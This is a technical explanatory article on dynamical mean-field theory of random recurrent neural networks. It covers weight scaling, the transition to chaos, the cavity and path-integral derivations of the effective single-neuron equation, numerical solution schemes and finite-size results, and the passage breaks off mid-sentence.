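# Dynamical mean-field theory of random recurrent networks and of learning in neural networks

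## Random recurrent networks and the quantities that describe them

Dynamical mean-field theory, or DMFT, is a method from statistical physics for describing a very large system with random interactions by following one representative member. Physicists developed it for spin glasses, magnetic materials in which the interactions between atoms have random strengths and signs. In a neural network, the method replaces the thousands of neurons that feed into one neuron with a random signal, and requires that signal to have the same statistics as the activity it replaces. In 1988 Haim Sompolinsky, Andrea Crisanti and Hans-Jürgen Sommers used it to show that a large network with random connections goes from silence to chaos once the connections are strong enough. Theorists have since applied the method to deep networks, to learning and, outside neuroscience, to ecosystems with many interacting species.

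### The standard network

A recurrent network is one whose neurons feed back on each other, so that its activity can continue without any input from outside. The version that Sompolinsky, Crisanti and Sommers studied has $N$ neurons that obey

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = -x_i + \text{input} + \sum_{j=1}^{N} J_{ij}\,\phi(x_j).$$

Here $x_i$ is the state of neuron $i$, roughly its membrane potential, and $\phi(x_i)$ is its output to other neurons, roughly its firing rate. The usual choice is $\phi(x) = \tanh(x)$, which is close to $x$ when $x$ is small and levels off at $+1$ for large positive $x$ and $-1$ for large negative $x$. A negative output stands for activity below some baseline. The term $-x_i$ is a leak. With zero total input, $x_i$ decays as $e^{-t}$, and with a constant total input of 0.5 it settles at 0.5. The unit of time is the neuron's time constant. For now the outside input is zero.

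The weight $J_{ij}$ is the strength of the connection from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$, positive for excitation and negative for inhibition. The weights are independent Gaussian random numbers with mean 0 and variance $g^2/N$. The gain $g$ is the only free parameter. Some papers put it elsewhere. *Path Integral Approach to Random Neural Networks* (Crisanti and Sompolinsky, 2018), for example, gives the weights variance $1/N$ and writes the output as $\phi(g h_i)$. Setting $x_i = g h_i$ turns its equation into the one above.

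The factor $1/N$ in the variance makes a typical weight of size $g/\sqrt{N}$, which keeps the typical size of the summed input to a neuron from changing with $N$. The input has $N$ terms with random signs, which mostly cancel, so if the weights had a fixed size, the sum would grow as $\sqrt{N}$ rather than $N$. The table gives the typical size of the input for three ways of scaling the weights, with $g = 2$ and a typical output of size 0.5.

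| Typical size of a weight | $N = 100$ | $N = 10{,}000$ | $N = 1{,}000{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2$ | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| $2/\sqrt{N}$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $2/N$ | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

In the first row the input pins almost every neuron at $+1$ or $-1$, and in the last row the neurons hardly affect each other. Only the $1/\sqrt{N}$ scaling keeps the typical input to a neuron about the same size as the network grows. The arithmetic treats the outputs as independent of the weights. This is only approximately true, because the weights shape the activity, and a proper derivation has to account for the dependence. The scaling depends on the number of inputs per neuron rather than on the size of the network. *Topological Origin of the Diversity of Timescales in Recurrent Neural Circuits* (2026) uses the same equation for sparse networks in which a neuron has $K$ connections on average, and scales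 the weights as $g/\sqrt{K}$.

The scaling of the weights also determines what kind of theory is possible. Geman (1982), in *Almost Sure Stable Oscillations in a Large System of Randomly Coupled Equations*, proved a theorem about weights that scale as $1/N$ and have a nonzero mean. By the law of large numbers, the summed input to every neuron in a population then approaches the same value, the average weight times the average output, and the neurons all end up following one common trajectory. In a simulation with two populations of 80 neurons each, the network's oscillation was nearly indistinguishable from the one predicted by two equations, but with 7 neurons in each population it looked quite different. If the mean weight is zero, the input vanishes in this limit, so Geman suggested scaling the weights as $1/\sqrt{N}$. The average input is then still zero, but the fluctuations around it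 survive and differ from neuron to neuron. A theory of such a network therefore has to describe a fluctuating signal rather than a single average value.

### Symmetric and asymmetric weights

Whether $J_{ij}$ equals $J_{ji}$ makes a large difference to what the network can do. With symmetric weights there is an energy function, a quantity that can only go down as the network runs. Crisanti and Sompolinsky write down a quadratic one, but its gradient matches the network's equation exactly only where $\phi$ has slope one. For $\tanh$ a function that works is

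$$E = -\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} J_{ij}\,\phi(x_i)\phi(x_j) + \sum_i \left[x_i\phi(x_i) - \ln\cosh x_i\right].$$

Differentiating it along a trajectory, and using $J_{ij} = J_{ji}$, gives

$$\frac{dE}{dt} = -\sum_i \phi'(x_i)\left(\frac{dx_i}{dt}\right)^2.$$

The slope $\phi'$ is positive everywhere, so $E$ falls whenever any neuron's state is changing. $E$ also has a lower bound, because the outputs stay between $-1$ and $+1$. The network must therefore settle at a fixed point. For example, two neurons that excite each other with weight 2 settle with both states near $1.92$ or both near $-1.92$, depending on where they start.

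With asymmetric weights this argument fails at the differentiation step, and in general no energy function exists. Crisanti and Sompolinsky note that limit cycles (repeating oscillations) and chaos then become possible alongside fixed points. A limit cycle needs only two neurons. Suppose each excites itself with weight 2, the first excites the second with weight 2, and the second inhibits the first with weight $-2$. A rise in the first neuron's activity raises the second's, which then lowers the first's, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. Chaos in continuous time needs at least three neurons. In the standard network $J_{ij}$ and $J_{ji}$ are drawn independently, so the weights are asymmetric and the activity need not settle to a fixed point.

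### Disorder, noise and chaos

The weights are drawn at random once and stay fixed while the network runs. Physicists call this quenched disorder. Noise, by contrast, takes a new value at every moment. Running a network of 1,000 neurons twice with the same million weights and the same initial state produces the same activity both times, but drawing new weights changes the activity of every neuron.

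Since the details depend on the draw, the theory works with averages over the population. The most important is the autocorrelation function, which comes in two versions, one for the states and one for the outputs:

$$\Delta(t,s) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i x_i(t)\,x_i(s), \qquad C(t,s) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \phi_i(t)\,\phi_i(s),$$

where $\phi_i(t)$ is short for $\phi(x_i(t))$. Both measure how much the activity at time $t$ still resembles the activity at time $s$. Once the network has settled into a steady regime, they depend only on the lag $\tau = t - s$. At a fixed point, $\Delta$ is the same at every lag. If every neuron oscillates with a period of 10 time units, $\Delta$ returns to its starting value every 10 units. In the chaotic state, $\Delta$ decays to zero as the lag grows.

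An average of this kind is self-averaging if it takes nearly the same value in almost every draw of the weights, with the differences vanishing as $N$ grows. For example, the mean square of $N$ independent standard Gaussian numbers is close to 1, with a typical error of 0.14 for $N = 100$ and 0.014 for $N = 10{,}000$. Neurons in a network are not independent, so self-averaging there has to be shown separately. Blumenthal (2025), in *Building Intuition for Dynamical Mean-Field Theory*, does the calculation for an exactly solvable linear network, where the population average of the random drive on each unit varies between draws with a variance of order $1/N$. For the standard network, Helias and Dahmen (2019), in *Statistical field theory for neural networks*, assume self-averaging and later check that it holds to leading order in $N$. In practice, self-averaging means that one simulation of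 a large network can replace an average over many, although the trajectory of any particular neuron does not self-average at any network size. Helias and Dahmen simulate a network of 5,000 neurons at $g = 2$ and compare its autocorrelation with the theoretical curve for infinite $N$.

In the standard network, the random signal that replaces the rest of the network must be colored noise, meaning that its values at different times are correlated. This is because it represents a neuron's input, which is a weighted sum of outputs that each vary smoothly in time. White noise has no correlation between its values at different times, however close together, and has equal power at all frequencies. A single leaky neuron turns white noise into colored noise. For example, if $dx/dt = -x + \xi(t)$, where $\xi$ is white noise with correlation $\langle \xi(t)\xi(s)\rangle = 2\,\delta(t-s)$, then the state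 $x$ has autocorrelation $e^{-|\tau|}$ at time lag $\tau$, which is 0.37 after one time constant and 0.05 after three.

The signal $x$ in this example is also a Gaussian process, meaning a random function whose values at any finite set of times have a joint Gaussian distribution. Its mean and autocorrelation determine all its other statistics. For example, if $x$ equals 2 now, its expected value one time constant later is $2 \times 0.37 = 0.74$, with a variance of 0.86. A theory that can show the input to be Gaussian therefore needs to find only a function of two times, instead of the full statistics of $N$ neurons.

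Irregular activity need not be chaotic, and an autocorrelation function that decays to zero does not settle the matter. (The noisy leaky neuron has one, and two copies of it that receive the same noise converge.) The test for chaos is the largest Lyapunov exponent $\lambda$, the average exponential rate at which two nearly identical states of the same network move apart:

$$\lambda = \lim_{t\to\infty}\;\lim_{d(0)\to 0}\;\frac{1}{t}\ln\frac{d(t)}{d(0)},$$

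where $d(t)$ is the distance between them. With $\lambda = 0.1$, an initial difference of one part in a million reaches order one after about 138 time constants. With $\lambda = -0.1$ it shrinks away. A network of $N$ neurons has $N$ such exponents, one for each independent direction of displacement. As Clark (2026), in *Lyapunov spectrum of random neural networks*, explains, a generic displacement has some component along the fastest-growing direction, and so the largest exponent takes over in the end.

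### When silence becomes unstable

Without input, $x_i = 0$ for every neuron is always a solution. Whether the network stays near this silent state is a question about small perturbations, for which $\tanh(x)$ is close to $x$ and the equation becomes linear:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = -x_i + \sum_j J_{ij}\,x_j.$$

A perturbation along an eigenvector of $J$ with eigenvalue $\mu$ evolves as $e^{(\mu - 1)t}$. It decays if $\operatorname{Re}\mu < 1$ and grows if $\operatorname{Re}\mu > 1$, while the imaginary part of $\mu$ only makes it oscillate.

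By the circular law of random matrix theory, the eigenvalues of $J$ fill a disk of radius $g$ in the complex plane with uniform density as $N \to \infty$. A rough argument explains the radius. Multiplying a vector of length 1 by $J$ gives a vector with $N$ components, each of variance $g^2/N$, so its length is about $g$. Each further multiplication scales the length by about $g$ again, and the largest eigenvalue in absolute value sets this long-run factor.

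The rightmost point of the disk is at $g$. For $g < 1$ every perturbation decays and the silent state is stable. For $g > 1$ some perturbations grow, the fastest at rate $g - 1$, which is the largest Lyapunov exponent of the silent state. Many directions grow even just above the threshold. At $g = 1.1$ about 1.6 percent of the disk lies to the right of 1, which corresponds to about 160 growing directions in a network of 10,000 neurons, and at $g = 2$ the share is nearly 20 percent. The threshold is sharp only in the limit of infinite network size. *Optimal system size for complex dynamics in random neural networks near criticality* (2013) points out that in a finite network a few eigenvalues can land slightly outside the disk, so a particular draw can be unstable a little below $g = 1$.

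In the network with $\tanh$, chaos does begin at $g = 1$, but the linear argument does not establish this. At $g = 2$ the fastest-growing perturbation grows as $e^t$, so one of size 0.001 reaches order one after about seven time constants. By then $\tanh(x)$ is no longer close to $x$. The linear equation predicts unlimited growth, but in the real network the outputs saturate and the activity stays bounded. Saturation also couples the eigenvectors, which evolve separately in the linear equation. The stability of the new activity depends on the slopes $\phi'(x_j)$, which now differ between neurons and change over time, so the eigenvalues of $J$ alone no longer determine it.

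The symmetric network shows that the silent state's loss of stability does not determine where the activity goes next. If the weights have the same variance but $J_{ij} = J_{ji}$, the eigenvalues are real and follow Wigner's semicircle law, which Blumenthal derives, and they extend to $2g$. The silent state therefore loses stability at $g = 1/2$, but the energy function guarantees that the network still comes to rest at a fixed point.

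Two further results show that the linearized equation does not fully describe the network. The equation contains $\phi$ only through its slope at zero, but *Discontinuous transition to chaos in a canonical random neural network* (2024) shows that for other choices of $\phi$ chaos can set in abruptly, with a Lyapunov exponent already well above zero at onset. A linear equation with an invertible matrix has exactly one equilibrium, but Wainrib and Touboul (2012), in *Topological and Dynamical Complexity of Random Neural Networks*, estimated the average number of equilibria in the random network and found that it explodes near the transition.

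### Origins before 1988

Shun-ichi Amari studied random networks of continuous-valued neurons in 1972. Geman traces his model to that work, as do Crisanti and Sompolinsky. Geman came close to the later theory in the last section of his 1982 paper, where he conjectured that, with zero-mean weights and $1/\sqrt{N}$ scaling, any small, fixed set of neurons in a very large network behave as independent Gaussian processes with a common correlation function, and that this function satisfies an equation in which it appears on both sides. A proof existed only for linear $\phi$. Geman called the underlying assumption "local chaos", by which he meant near-independence of the neurons, not sensitivity to initial conditions.

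The tools used in the 1988 work came from physics. Helias and Dahmen trace them to Martin, Siggia and Rose, whose formalism De Dominicis and Janssen developed further in the 1970s. The formalism pairs every variable of a system with an auxiliary one, the response field, so that a single calculation gives both the correlations of the activity and its response to small perturbations. In 1981 Sompolinsky and Annette Zippelius used these methods to reduce the dynamics of a spin glass to one spin in a fluctuating field, with the statistics of the field determined self-consistently. According to *Efficient coding with chaotic neural networks* (2024), the 1988 paper added the link between this kind of theory and chaos, which arises from the disorder in the connections. The 1988 paper was a short letter that left out most of the derivation. Crisanti and Sompolinsky published a full version only in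 2018, expanding an unpublished manuscript from 1988.

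## How the random weights become a Gaussian noise

In the standard network, the other neurons affect neuron $i$ only through its summed input,

$$\eta_i(t) = \sum_{j=1}^{N} J_{ij}\,\phi(x_j(t)).$$

Suppose for a moment that the outputs $\phi(x_j(t))$ were fixed functions of time that had nothing to do with the weights. Then $\eta_i(t)$ would be a sum of $N$ independent Gaussian terms with mean zero, and its values at any set of times would be jointly Gaussian. (For weights with another distribution, the central limit theorem gives the same result when $N$ is large.) Since $J_{ij}$ and $J_{ik}$ are independent for $j \neq k$, only the squares survive in the covariance:

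$$\langle \eta_i(t)\,\eta_i(s)\rangle = \frac{g^2}{N}\sum_j \phi(x_j(t))\,\phi(x_j(s)) = g^2\,C(t,s).$$

Two different neurons have different incoming weights, so their inputs would be independent. The network would then separate into $N$ copies of a single neuron that obeys

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -x + \eta(t), \qquad \langle\eta(t)\eta(s)\rangle = g^2 C(t,s), \qquad C(t,s) = \langle\phi(x(t))\,\phi(x(s))\rangle,$$

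where the angle brackets are averages over the noise $\eta$. This is the effective single-neuron equation. The noise determines $x$, $x$ determines $C$, and $C$ has to be the function that went into the noise.

The equation is correct for independent weights, but the argument for it has a gap. The outputs depend on the weights, because each $x_j$ solves equations that contain all of them. Neuron $i$ influences neuron $j$ through $J_{ji}$, and that influence returns to neuron $i$ multiplied by $J_{ij}$. Each of these $N$ loops contributes a product $J_{ij}J_{ji}$. If the weights are symmetric, the product is $J_{ij}^2$, with mean $g^2/N$, so the loops add up to order $g^2$ however large the network is. The argument never uses $J_{ji}$, so it would give the same answer for symmetric weights, where that answer is wrong. *Introduction to dynamical mean-field theory of randomly connected neural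 networks* (Zou and Huang, 2023) attributes the failure to this correlation between $J_{ij}$ and the output of neuron $j$.

### Adding one neuron

The cavity method starts with a network of $N$ neurons with trajectories $x_j(t)$ and adds one more, neuron 0, with new random incoming weights $J_{0j}$ and outgoing weights $J_{j0}$. The original trajectories are independent of the new weights because the original network did not contain those weights.

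The new neuron sends an extra input $J_{k0}\,\phi(x_0(t))$ to each old neuron $k$. This input is of order $1/\sqrt{N}$, so its effect on the outputs is approximately linear:

$$\phi(x_j(t)) \;\to\; \phi(x_j(t)) + \sum_k \int_0^t R^{\phi}_{jk}(t,s)\,J_{k0}\,\phi(x_0(s))\,ds.$$

Here $R^{\phi}_{jk}(t,s)$ is the change in neuron $j$'s output at time $t$ per unit of small push to neuron $k$ at time $s$. Putting the changed outputs into the equation for neuron 0 gives

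$$\frac{dx_0}{dt} = -x_0 + \sum_j J_{0j}\,\phi(x_j(t)) + \int_0^t \Big[\sum_{j,k} J_{0j}\,R^{\phi}_{jk}(t,s)\,J_{k0}\Big]\phi(x_0(s))\,ds.$$

The $x_j$ in the sum over $j$ alone are the old trajectories, so the weights multiply functions that are independent of them, and the central-limit argument applies without the gap. The integral is the neuron's own past activity fed back to it through the network.

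We can estimate the size of the integral by splitting the double sum into terms with $j = k$ and terms with $j \neq k$. For $j = k$ there are $N$ products $J_{0j}J_{j0}$, each of size $g^2/N$. The two weights are independent, so the signs are random and the sum is of order $g^2/\sqrt{N}$. For $j \neq k$ there are about $N^2$ terms, but perturbing one neuron has only a weak effect on any other given neuron, and Zou and Huang take $R^{\phi}_{jk}$ to be of order $1/\sqrt{N}$. With random signs, this sum is of order $N \times (g^2/N) \times 1/\sqrt{N} = g^2/\sqrt{N}$. Both contributions are about one percent of $g^2$ in a network of 10,000 neurons, and they vanish as $N \to \infty$.

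With symmetric weights, the $j = k$ products are all positive, so the feedback remains as a memory term. *Disordered Dynamics in High Dimensions* (Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2026) applies the same steps to a linear network with symmetric weights and recovers Wigner's semicircle law from this term.

Neuron 0's weights are drawn from the same distribution as every other neuron's, so it is typical of the population. We can therefore replace the population average with an average over the noise that drives neuron 0, which gives the effective equation. This replacement assumes that $C$ is self-averaging.

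In a chaotic network, the small disturbance from the added neuron grows exponentially. With a Lyapunov exponent of 0.1 and $N = 10{,}000$, a disturbance of size $1/\sqrt{N} = 0.01$ reaches order one after about 46 time constants, and by then the linear approximation has failed. The time to failure grows only logarithmically with $N$, so the cavity argument must take the limit of infinite $N$ before the limit of long times.

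### The path integral

The path-integral derivation averages over the weights directly, without singling out a neuron. It also gives a systematic way to calculate corrections for finite $N$. Crisanti and Sompolinsky present the full derivation, as do Schücker, Goedeke and colleagues (2016) in *Functional methods for disordered neural networks*.

For given weights and a given initial state, the network follows exactly one trajectory. An integral over all conceivable trajectories, with a delta function that is zero except on the true one, therefore equals one:

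$$Z = \int \mathcal{D}x\,\prod_i \delta\Big(\dot x_i + x_i - \sum_j J_{ij}\,\phi(x_j) - b_i\Big) = 1.$$

Here $\mathcal{D}x$ is an integral over the state of every neuron at every time step, and $b_i(t)$ is a small external input that we set to zero at the end. A delta function that enforces an equation normally introduces a Jacobian factor, but this factor is one if time advances in small steps and each new state depends only on the previous one.

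The next step writes each delta function as a Fourier integral, $\delta(y) = \int e^{-i\hat x y}\,d\hat x/2\pi$. Every neuron thereby acquires a second variable at every time, the response field $\hat x_i(t)$:

$$Z = \int \mathcal{D}x\,\mathcal{D}\hat x\;\exp\Big[-i\sum_i\int \hat x_i\Big(\dot x_i + x_i - \sum_j J_{ij}\,\phi(x_j) - b_i\Big)dt\Big].$$

Differentiating with respect to $b_i(s)$ multiplies the integrand by $i\hat x_i(s)$. The average of $x_i(t)\,i\hat x_i(s)$ is therefore the response of neuron $i$ at time $t$ to a push at time $s$, which is why $\hat x_i$ is called the response field. Because $Z = 1$ for every $b$, any average that contains only response fields is zero.

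Each weight now appears linearly in the exponent, in a factor $\exp(iJ_{ij}\int\hat x_i\,\phi(x_j)\,dt)$. Its Gaussian average is $\exp[-\frac{g^2}{2N}(\int\hat x_i\,\phi(x_j)\,dt)^2]$. Writing the square as a double integral over $t$ and $s$, and summing over all pairs of neurons, turns the exponent into

$$-\frac{g^2}{2}\sum_i\iint \hat x_i(t)\,C(t,s)\,\hat x_i(s)\,dt\,ds, \qquad C(t,s) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j\phi(x_j(t))\,\phi(x_j(s)).$$

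If neurons have no connections to themselves, the sum leaves out the pairs with $i = j$, which changes the result by order $1/N$. Because $Z$ equals one for every draw of the weights, it is enough to average $Z$ itself. Equilibrium theories of spin glasses have to average the logarithm of $Z$ instead, commonly with the replica trick.

The weights are gone, and the neurons now interact only through $C$. To separate them, the derivation treats $C$ as a variable in its own right and enforces its definition with one more delta function, whose Fourier variable is the conjugate field $\hat C(t,s)$. The exponent then splits into $N$ identical parts:

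$$\bar Z = \int\mathcal{D}C\,\mathcal{D}\hat C\;\exp\Big\{N\Big[-\tfrac12\iint i\hat C\,C\,dt\,ds + \ln z\Big]\Big\},$$

where $z$ is a path integral for one neuron:

$$z = \int\mathcal{D}x\,\mathcal{D}\hat x\;\exp\Big\{-i\int\hat x(\dot x + x - b)\,dt - \tfrac{g^2}{2}\iint\hat x\,C\,\hat x\,dt\,ds + \tfrac12\iint i\hat C\,\phi\,\phi\,dt\,ds\Big\}.$$

When $N$ is large, an integral of the form $\int e^{Nf}$ comes almost entirely from the neighborhood of a saddle point, where $f$ is stationary. In an ordinary real integral with $N = 10{,}000$, a point where $f$ is 0.01 below its maximum contributes less by a factor of $e^{100}$. Setting the derivatives with respect to $\hat C$ and $C$ to zero gives

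$$C(t,s) = \langle\phi(x(t))\,\phi(x(s))\rangle, \qquad i\hat C(t,s) = g^2\,\langle i\hat x(t)\,i\hat x(s)\rangle.$$

The condition on $C$ is the same self-consistency condition as before. Setting $\hat C = 0$ satisfies the condition on $\hat C$, because the one-neuron integral $z$ then equals one for any push $b$, so the average of two response fields vanishes, as the condition requires. A nonzero $\hat C$ would multiply the weight of each trajectory by a factor that depends on its outputs. Crisanti and Sompolinsky note that the total probability might then not be one, although it is one for every draw of the weights. Schücker and colleagues add that a nonzero $\hat C$ would lead to responses that violate causality.

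Apart from the neuron's own leak, only the term quadratic in $\hat x$ remains in $z$. The exponential of this term equals the average of $\exp(i\int\hat x\,\eta\,dt)$ over a Gaussian noise $\eta$ with covariance $g^2C(t,s)$. Substituting this average and integrating over $\hat x$ restores a delta function, now for $\dot x = -x + \eta + b$, which is the earlier effective equation when $b = 0$.

Neither derivation is a proof. The path-integral derivation manipulates integrals over infinitely many variables without rigorous justification, and it assumes that the saddle point dominates. Its advantage over the cavity argument is that it provides a way to calculate the terms beyond the saddle point. Crisanti and Sompolinsky use these terms to test whether the solutions are stable, which the effective equation alone does not determine.

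### The closed equations

Because $(1 + d/dt)\,x = \eta$, multiplying the effective equation at time $t$ by the same equation at time $s$ and averaging gives

$$\Big(1+\frac{\partial}{\partial t}\Big)\Big(1+\frac{\partial}{\partial s}\Big)\Delta(t,s) = g^2\,C(t,s).$$

Another relation has to give $C$ in terms of $\Delta$. Once the initial state no longer matters, $x(t) = \int_{-\infty}^{t}e^{-(t-u)}\eta(u)\,du$. This is a linear function of a Gaussian process, so $x$ is a Gaussian process too. The pair $x(t), x(s)$ has variances $\Delta(t,t)$ and $\Delta(s,s)$ and covariance $\Delta(t,s)$, and so

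$$C(t,s) = \iint Dz_1\,Dz_2\;\phi\big(\sqrt{\Delta(t,t)}\,z_1\big)\;\phi\Big(\tfrac{\Delta(t,s)}{\sqrt{\Delta(t,t)}}\,z_1 + \sqrt{\Delta(s,s)-\tfrac{\Delta(t,s)^2}{\Delta(t,t)}}\;z_2\Big),$$

with $Dz = e^{-z^2/2}\,dz/\sqrt{2\pi}$. The two equations are closed: they contain only $\Delta$, $C$, $g$ and the function $\phi$.

For $\tanh$ the integral needs a computer. For the very similar function $\phi(x) = \operatorname{erf}(\sqrt{\pi}\,x/2)$, which also has slope one at zero and levels off at $\pm1$, it has an exact form. If both variances equal $\Delta_0$,

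$$C = \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{\pi\Delta/2}{1+\pi\Delta_0/2}.$$

With $\Delta_0 = 1$, this gives $C = 0.42$ at $\Delta = 1$ and $C = 0.20$ at $\Delta = 0.5$. Saturation makes the outputs smaller than the states and slightly less correlated. When two states have a correlation of 0.5, their outputs have a correlation of 0.47.

In a steady regime everything depends only on the lag $\tau = t - s$, and the differential equation becomes

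$$\Delta(\tau) - \frac{d^2\Delta}{d\tau^2} = g^2\,C(\tau), \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad \Delta(\tau) = \frac{g^2}{2}\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}e^{-|\tau-\tau'|}\,C(\tau')\,d\tau'.$$

### Solving them numerically

The integral form leads directly to an iterative scheme for stationary activity:

1. Start with a guess that decays with the lag, such as $\Delta(\tau) = e^{-|\tau|}$, on a grid of lags.
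2. At each lag, calculate $C(\tau)$ from $\Delta(\tau)$ and $\Delta(0)$ with the Gaussian integral.
3. Convolve $C$ with $\frac{g^2}{2}e^{-|\tau|}$ to get a new $\Delta$.
4. Mix the new $\Delta$ with the old one, for example half and half, and repeat from step 2 until they agree.

The mixing, or damping, keeps the iteration from overshooting. When $g < 1$, the result is always zero, because $|\tanh x| \le |x|$ implies that $C(0)$ is at most $\Delta(0)$, so an undamped pass multiplies $\Delta(0)$ by at most $g^2$, or 0.81 at $g = 0.9$. When $g > 1$, a small $\Delta$ grows until $\tanh$ saturates. While activity is small, $C$ is nearly equal to $\Delta$, and the convolution multiplies the component at frequency $\omega$ by $g^2/(1+\omega^2)$, which is above one at low enough frequencies.

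The guess has to decay because, for $g > 1$, a nonzero constant $\Delta$ also solves the stationary equations. If $\Delta$ goes to zero at long lags, so do $C$ and its convolution, and therefore no iteration can turn a decaying function into a constant one.

Schücker and colleagues instead find $\Delta(0)$ by bisection, from a condition that makes $\Delta$ decay to zero, and then integrate the second-order equation outward from $\tau = 0$. At $g = 2$, $\Delta(0) = 1.924$, and the Gaussian integral then gives a noise variance of $g^2C(0) \approx 2.05$. This exceeds $\Delta(0)$ by 0.13, which is the variance of $dx/dt$, because the noise is $x + dx/dt$ and these two parts are uncorrelated at equal times in a steady regime.

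Outside a steady regime $\Delta$ depends on two times, but no iteration is necessary. With a time step $h$, the update $x(t+h) = (1-h)\,x(t) + h\,\eta(t)$ gives

$$\Delta(t{+}h,s{+}h) = (1-h)\big[\Delta(t,s{+}h)+\Delta(t{+}h,s)\big] - (1-h)^2\Delta(t,s) + h^2g^2C(t,s),$$

so that each value of $\Delta$ follows from earlier ones.

Zou and Huang describe a more general scheme, which also works when the weights are correlated and $x$ is no longer Gaussian. They draw many noise trajectories with the current guess for the covariance, solve the single-neuron equation for each, average the products of the outputs to get a new $C$, and repeat. This introduces sampling error and can take a lot of memory, since $C$ is a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix for 100 time units in steps of 0.1. Their simulations agree well with the solution, and the gap shrinks as $N$ grows. But they made the comparison at $g = 0.2$,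 which is far from chaos, with partly symmetric weights and added noise, so it tests the numerical method more than the theory.

### How random the noise is

The standard network's only sources of randomness are its weights and its initial state. The signal $\eta$ is noise in the sense that it varies randomly from neuron to neuron and from one draw of the weights to another. Yadav, Shaidurov and Kadmon (2026), in *Predictable Mean-Field Chaos in Random Recurrent Neural Networks*, found that whether it is also unpredictable over time depends on $\phi$. In the limit of infinite $N$, the exact past of a single neuron determines its entire future when $\phi$ is the error function, even though the network is chaotic, but not when $\phi$ is $\tanh$.

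The reason lies in the power spectrum $S(\omega)$, the Fourier transform of $\Delta(\tau)$. By a classical theorem on Gaussian processes, the past fixes the future if

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\frac{\ln S(\omega)}{1+\omega^2}\,d\omega = -\infty,$$

which requires the spectrum to fall off very fast at high frequencies. With the error function it falls exponentially, and the integral diverges. With $\tanh$ it falls more slowly than that, and the integral is finite. There is no conflict with chaos, which is about two nearby states of the whole network, while this result concerns one trajectory with an exactly known past.

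Yadav and colleagues forecast one neuron in a network of 10,000 with an error-function nonlinearity and $g = 1.5$, using the neuron's own past and the theoretical $\Delta$ but not the weights or the other neurons. Their forecast beat one based on a simple leaky process with the same correlation time. However, real observations are never exact, and the time over which the forecast stays accurate grows only as the logarithm of the number of independent components that one can resolve in the past signal. For most purposes, one can treat $\eta$ as ordinary colored noise.

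### Proofs and finite networks

Geman and Chii-Ruey Hwang wrote in the 1980s that some limits of this kind are easy to anticipate but "surprisingly difficult to prove". Their proof for linear $\phi$ covers independent weights from any distribution with mean zero and the right variance. *Universality in randomly connected neural networks* (Touboul, 2026) reviews the work since then and adds to it.

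In the 1990s Gérard Ben Arous and Alice Guionnet proved the limit for spin glasses with Gaussian couplings and noise acting on every spin. They considered the distribution of all $N$ trajectories in one system and showed that the probability of finding it away from a single limiting distribution falls exponentially with $N$. This type of result is called a large deviations result. The limit describes one spin with a self-consistent Gaussian input, as the physicists had predicted. *Large deviations for randomly connected neural networks* (2015) extends the approach to neural networks, including ones with neurons positioned in space, and *Universality for Langevin-like spin glass dynamics* (2019) covers non-Gaussian couplings. Mathematicians have also proved related limits for learning algorithms on random data.

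For a nonlinear $\phi$ in continuous time, Touboul proves convergence for independent weights whose tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's. These include weights that are $+g/\sqrt{N}$ or $-g/\sqrt{N}$ with equal probability. The proof bounds the difference between the trajectory distributions of a network with such weights and one with Gaussian weights.

The theorem does not cover the standard network, because it requires noise in every neuron and the standard network has none. It averages over the weights, so it does not give the behavior of a particular neuron in a particular network. It also holds on a fixed time interval as $N \to \infty$, while chaos and the stationary $\Delta$ concern long times. The convergence rate it guarantees is only logarithmic in $N$.

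Simulations converge much faster. Touboul simulated noisy networks of up to 8,000 neurons with eight distributions of weights, and compared each network with the solution of the effective equation. For four distributions with light tails, the distance between the network and the solution was 0.91 to 1.13 times the sampling error of $N$ independent solutions of that equation. For log-normal weights, which no theorem covers, this ratio fell from 1.31 to 1.04 as the network grew. Convergence was slowest for weights with power-law tails whose variance is only just finite. If the variance is infinite, the Gaussian theory no longer applies, because a few very large weights dominate each neuron's input and make the neuron unlike its neighbors.

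Because the exponent of the path integral contains a factor $N$, $C$ varies between draws of the weights by an amount of order $1/\sqrt{N}$, and its average over draws differs from the infinite-$N$ limit by order $1/N$. In Touboul's simulations, the error in the correlation function falls as $1/\sqrt{N}$, and so do the differences in the average output between draws. *Mean-field dynamics of a random neural network with noise* (2015) also finds a shift of order $1/N$ and fluctuations of order $1/\sqrt{N}$ in the average firing rate of a related model. Its theory usually predicted the rate to within 5 percent when the noise was weak and the network had more than 100 neurons.

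One can therefore check the theory by averaging over many small networks instead of simulating one large one. Up to constants of order one, a single network of 1,000 neurons deviates from the theory by about 3 percent. Averaging over 100 such networks reduces the random part of this deviation to 0.3 percent and leaves a systematic shift of about 0.1 percent.

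## The 1988 network and its transition to chaos

For $g > 1$ the stationary equation $\Delta - \Delta'' = g^2C$ has infinitely many solutions besides silence. In *Chaos in random neural networks*, Sompolinsky, Crisanti and Sommers (1988) determined which of them a network follows. They also reported the transition to chaos, and the autocorrelation function and largest Lyapunov exponent of the chaotic phase. They argued that the number of positive Lyapunov exponents is proportional to $N$, but left the full set of exponents as an open problem, which Clark solved in 2026. Crisanti and Sompolinsky (2018) added the spectrum of fluctuations around each solution and used it to argue systematically that a network follows only one of them.

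### A particle in a potential

At a given gain, the output correlation $C$ depends on the lag only through $\Delta(\tau)$, and it also depends on the variance $\Delta_0 = \Delta(0)$. The stationary equation can therefore be written as

$$\frac{d^2\Delta}{d\tau^2} = -\frac{\partial V}{\partial\Delta}, \qquad V(\Delta;\Delta_0) = -\frac{\Delta^2}{2} + g^2\int_0^{\Delta}C(u;\Delta_0)\,du.$$

This is Newton's law for a particle of mass one, with $\Delta$ as its position and the lag $\tau$ as time. The particle starts at $\Delta_0$, and it is at rest there because $\Delta(\tau)$ is smooth and symmetric around $\tau = 0$. There is no friction, so the energy $\frac12(\Delta')^2 + V$ keeps its initial value $V(\Delta_0;\Delta_0)$. An autocorrelation cannot exceed the variance in magnitude, so the particle stays between $-\Delta_0$ and $\Delta_0$.

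The unusual feature is that the potential depends on where the particle starts. Choosing a different $\Delta_0$ changes the whole landscape, so each starting point needs its own potential. For small $\Delta$,

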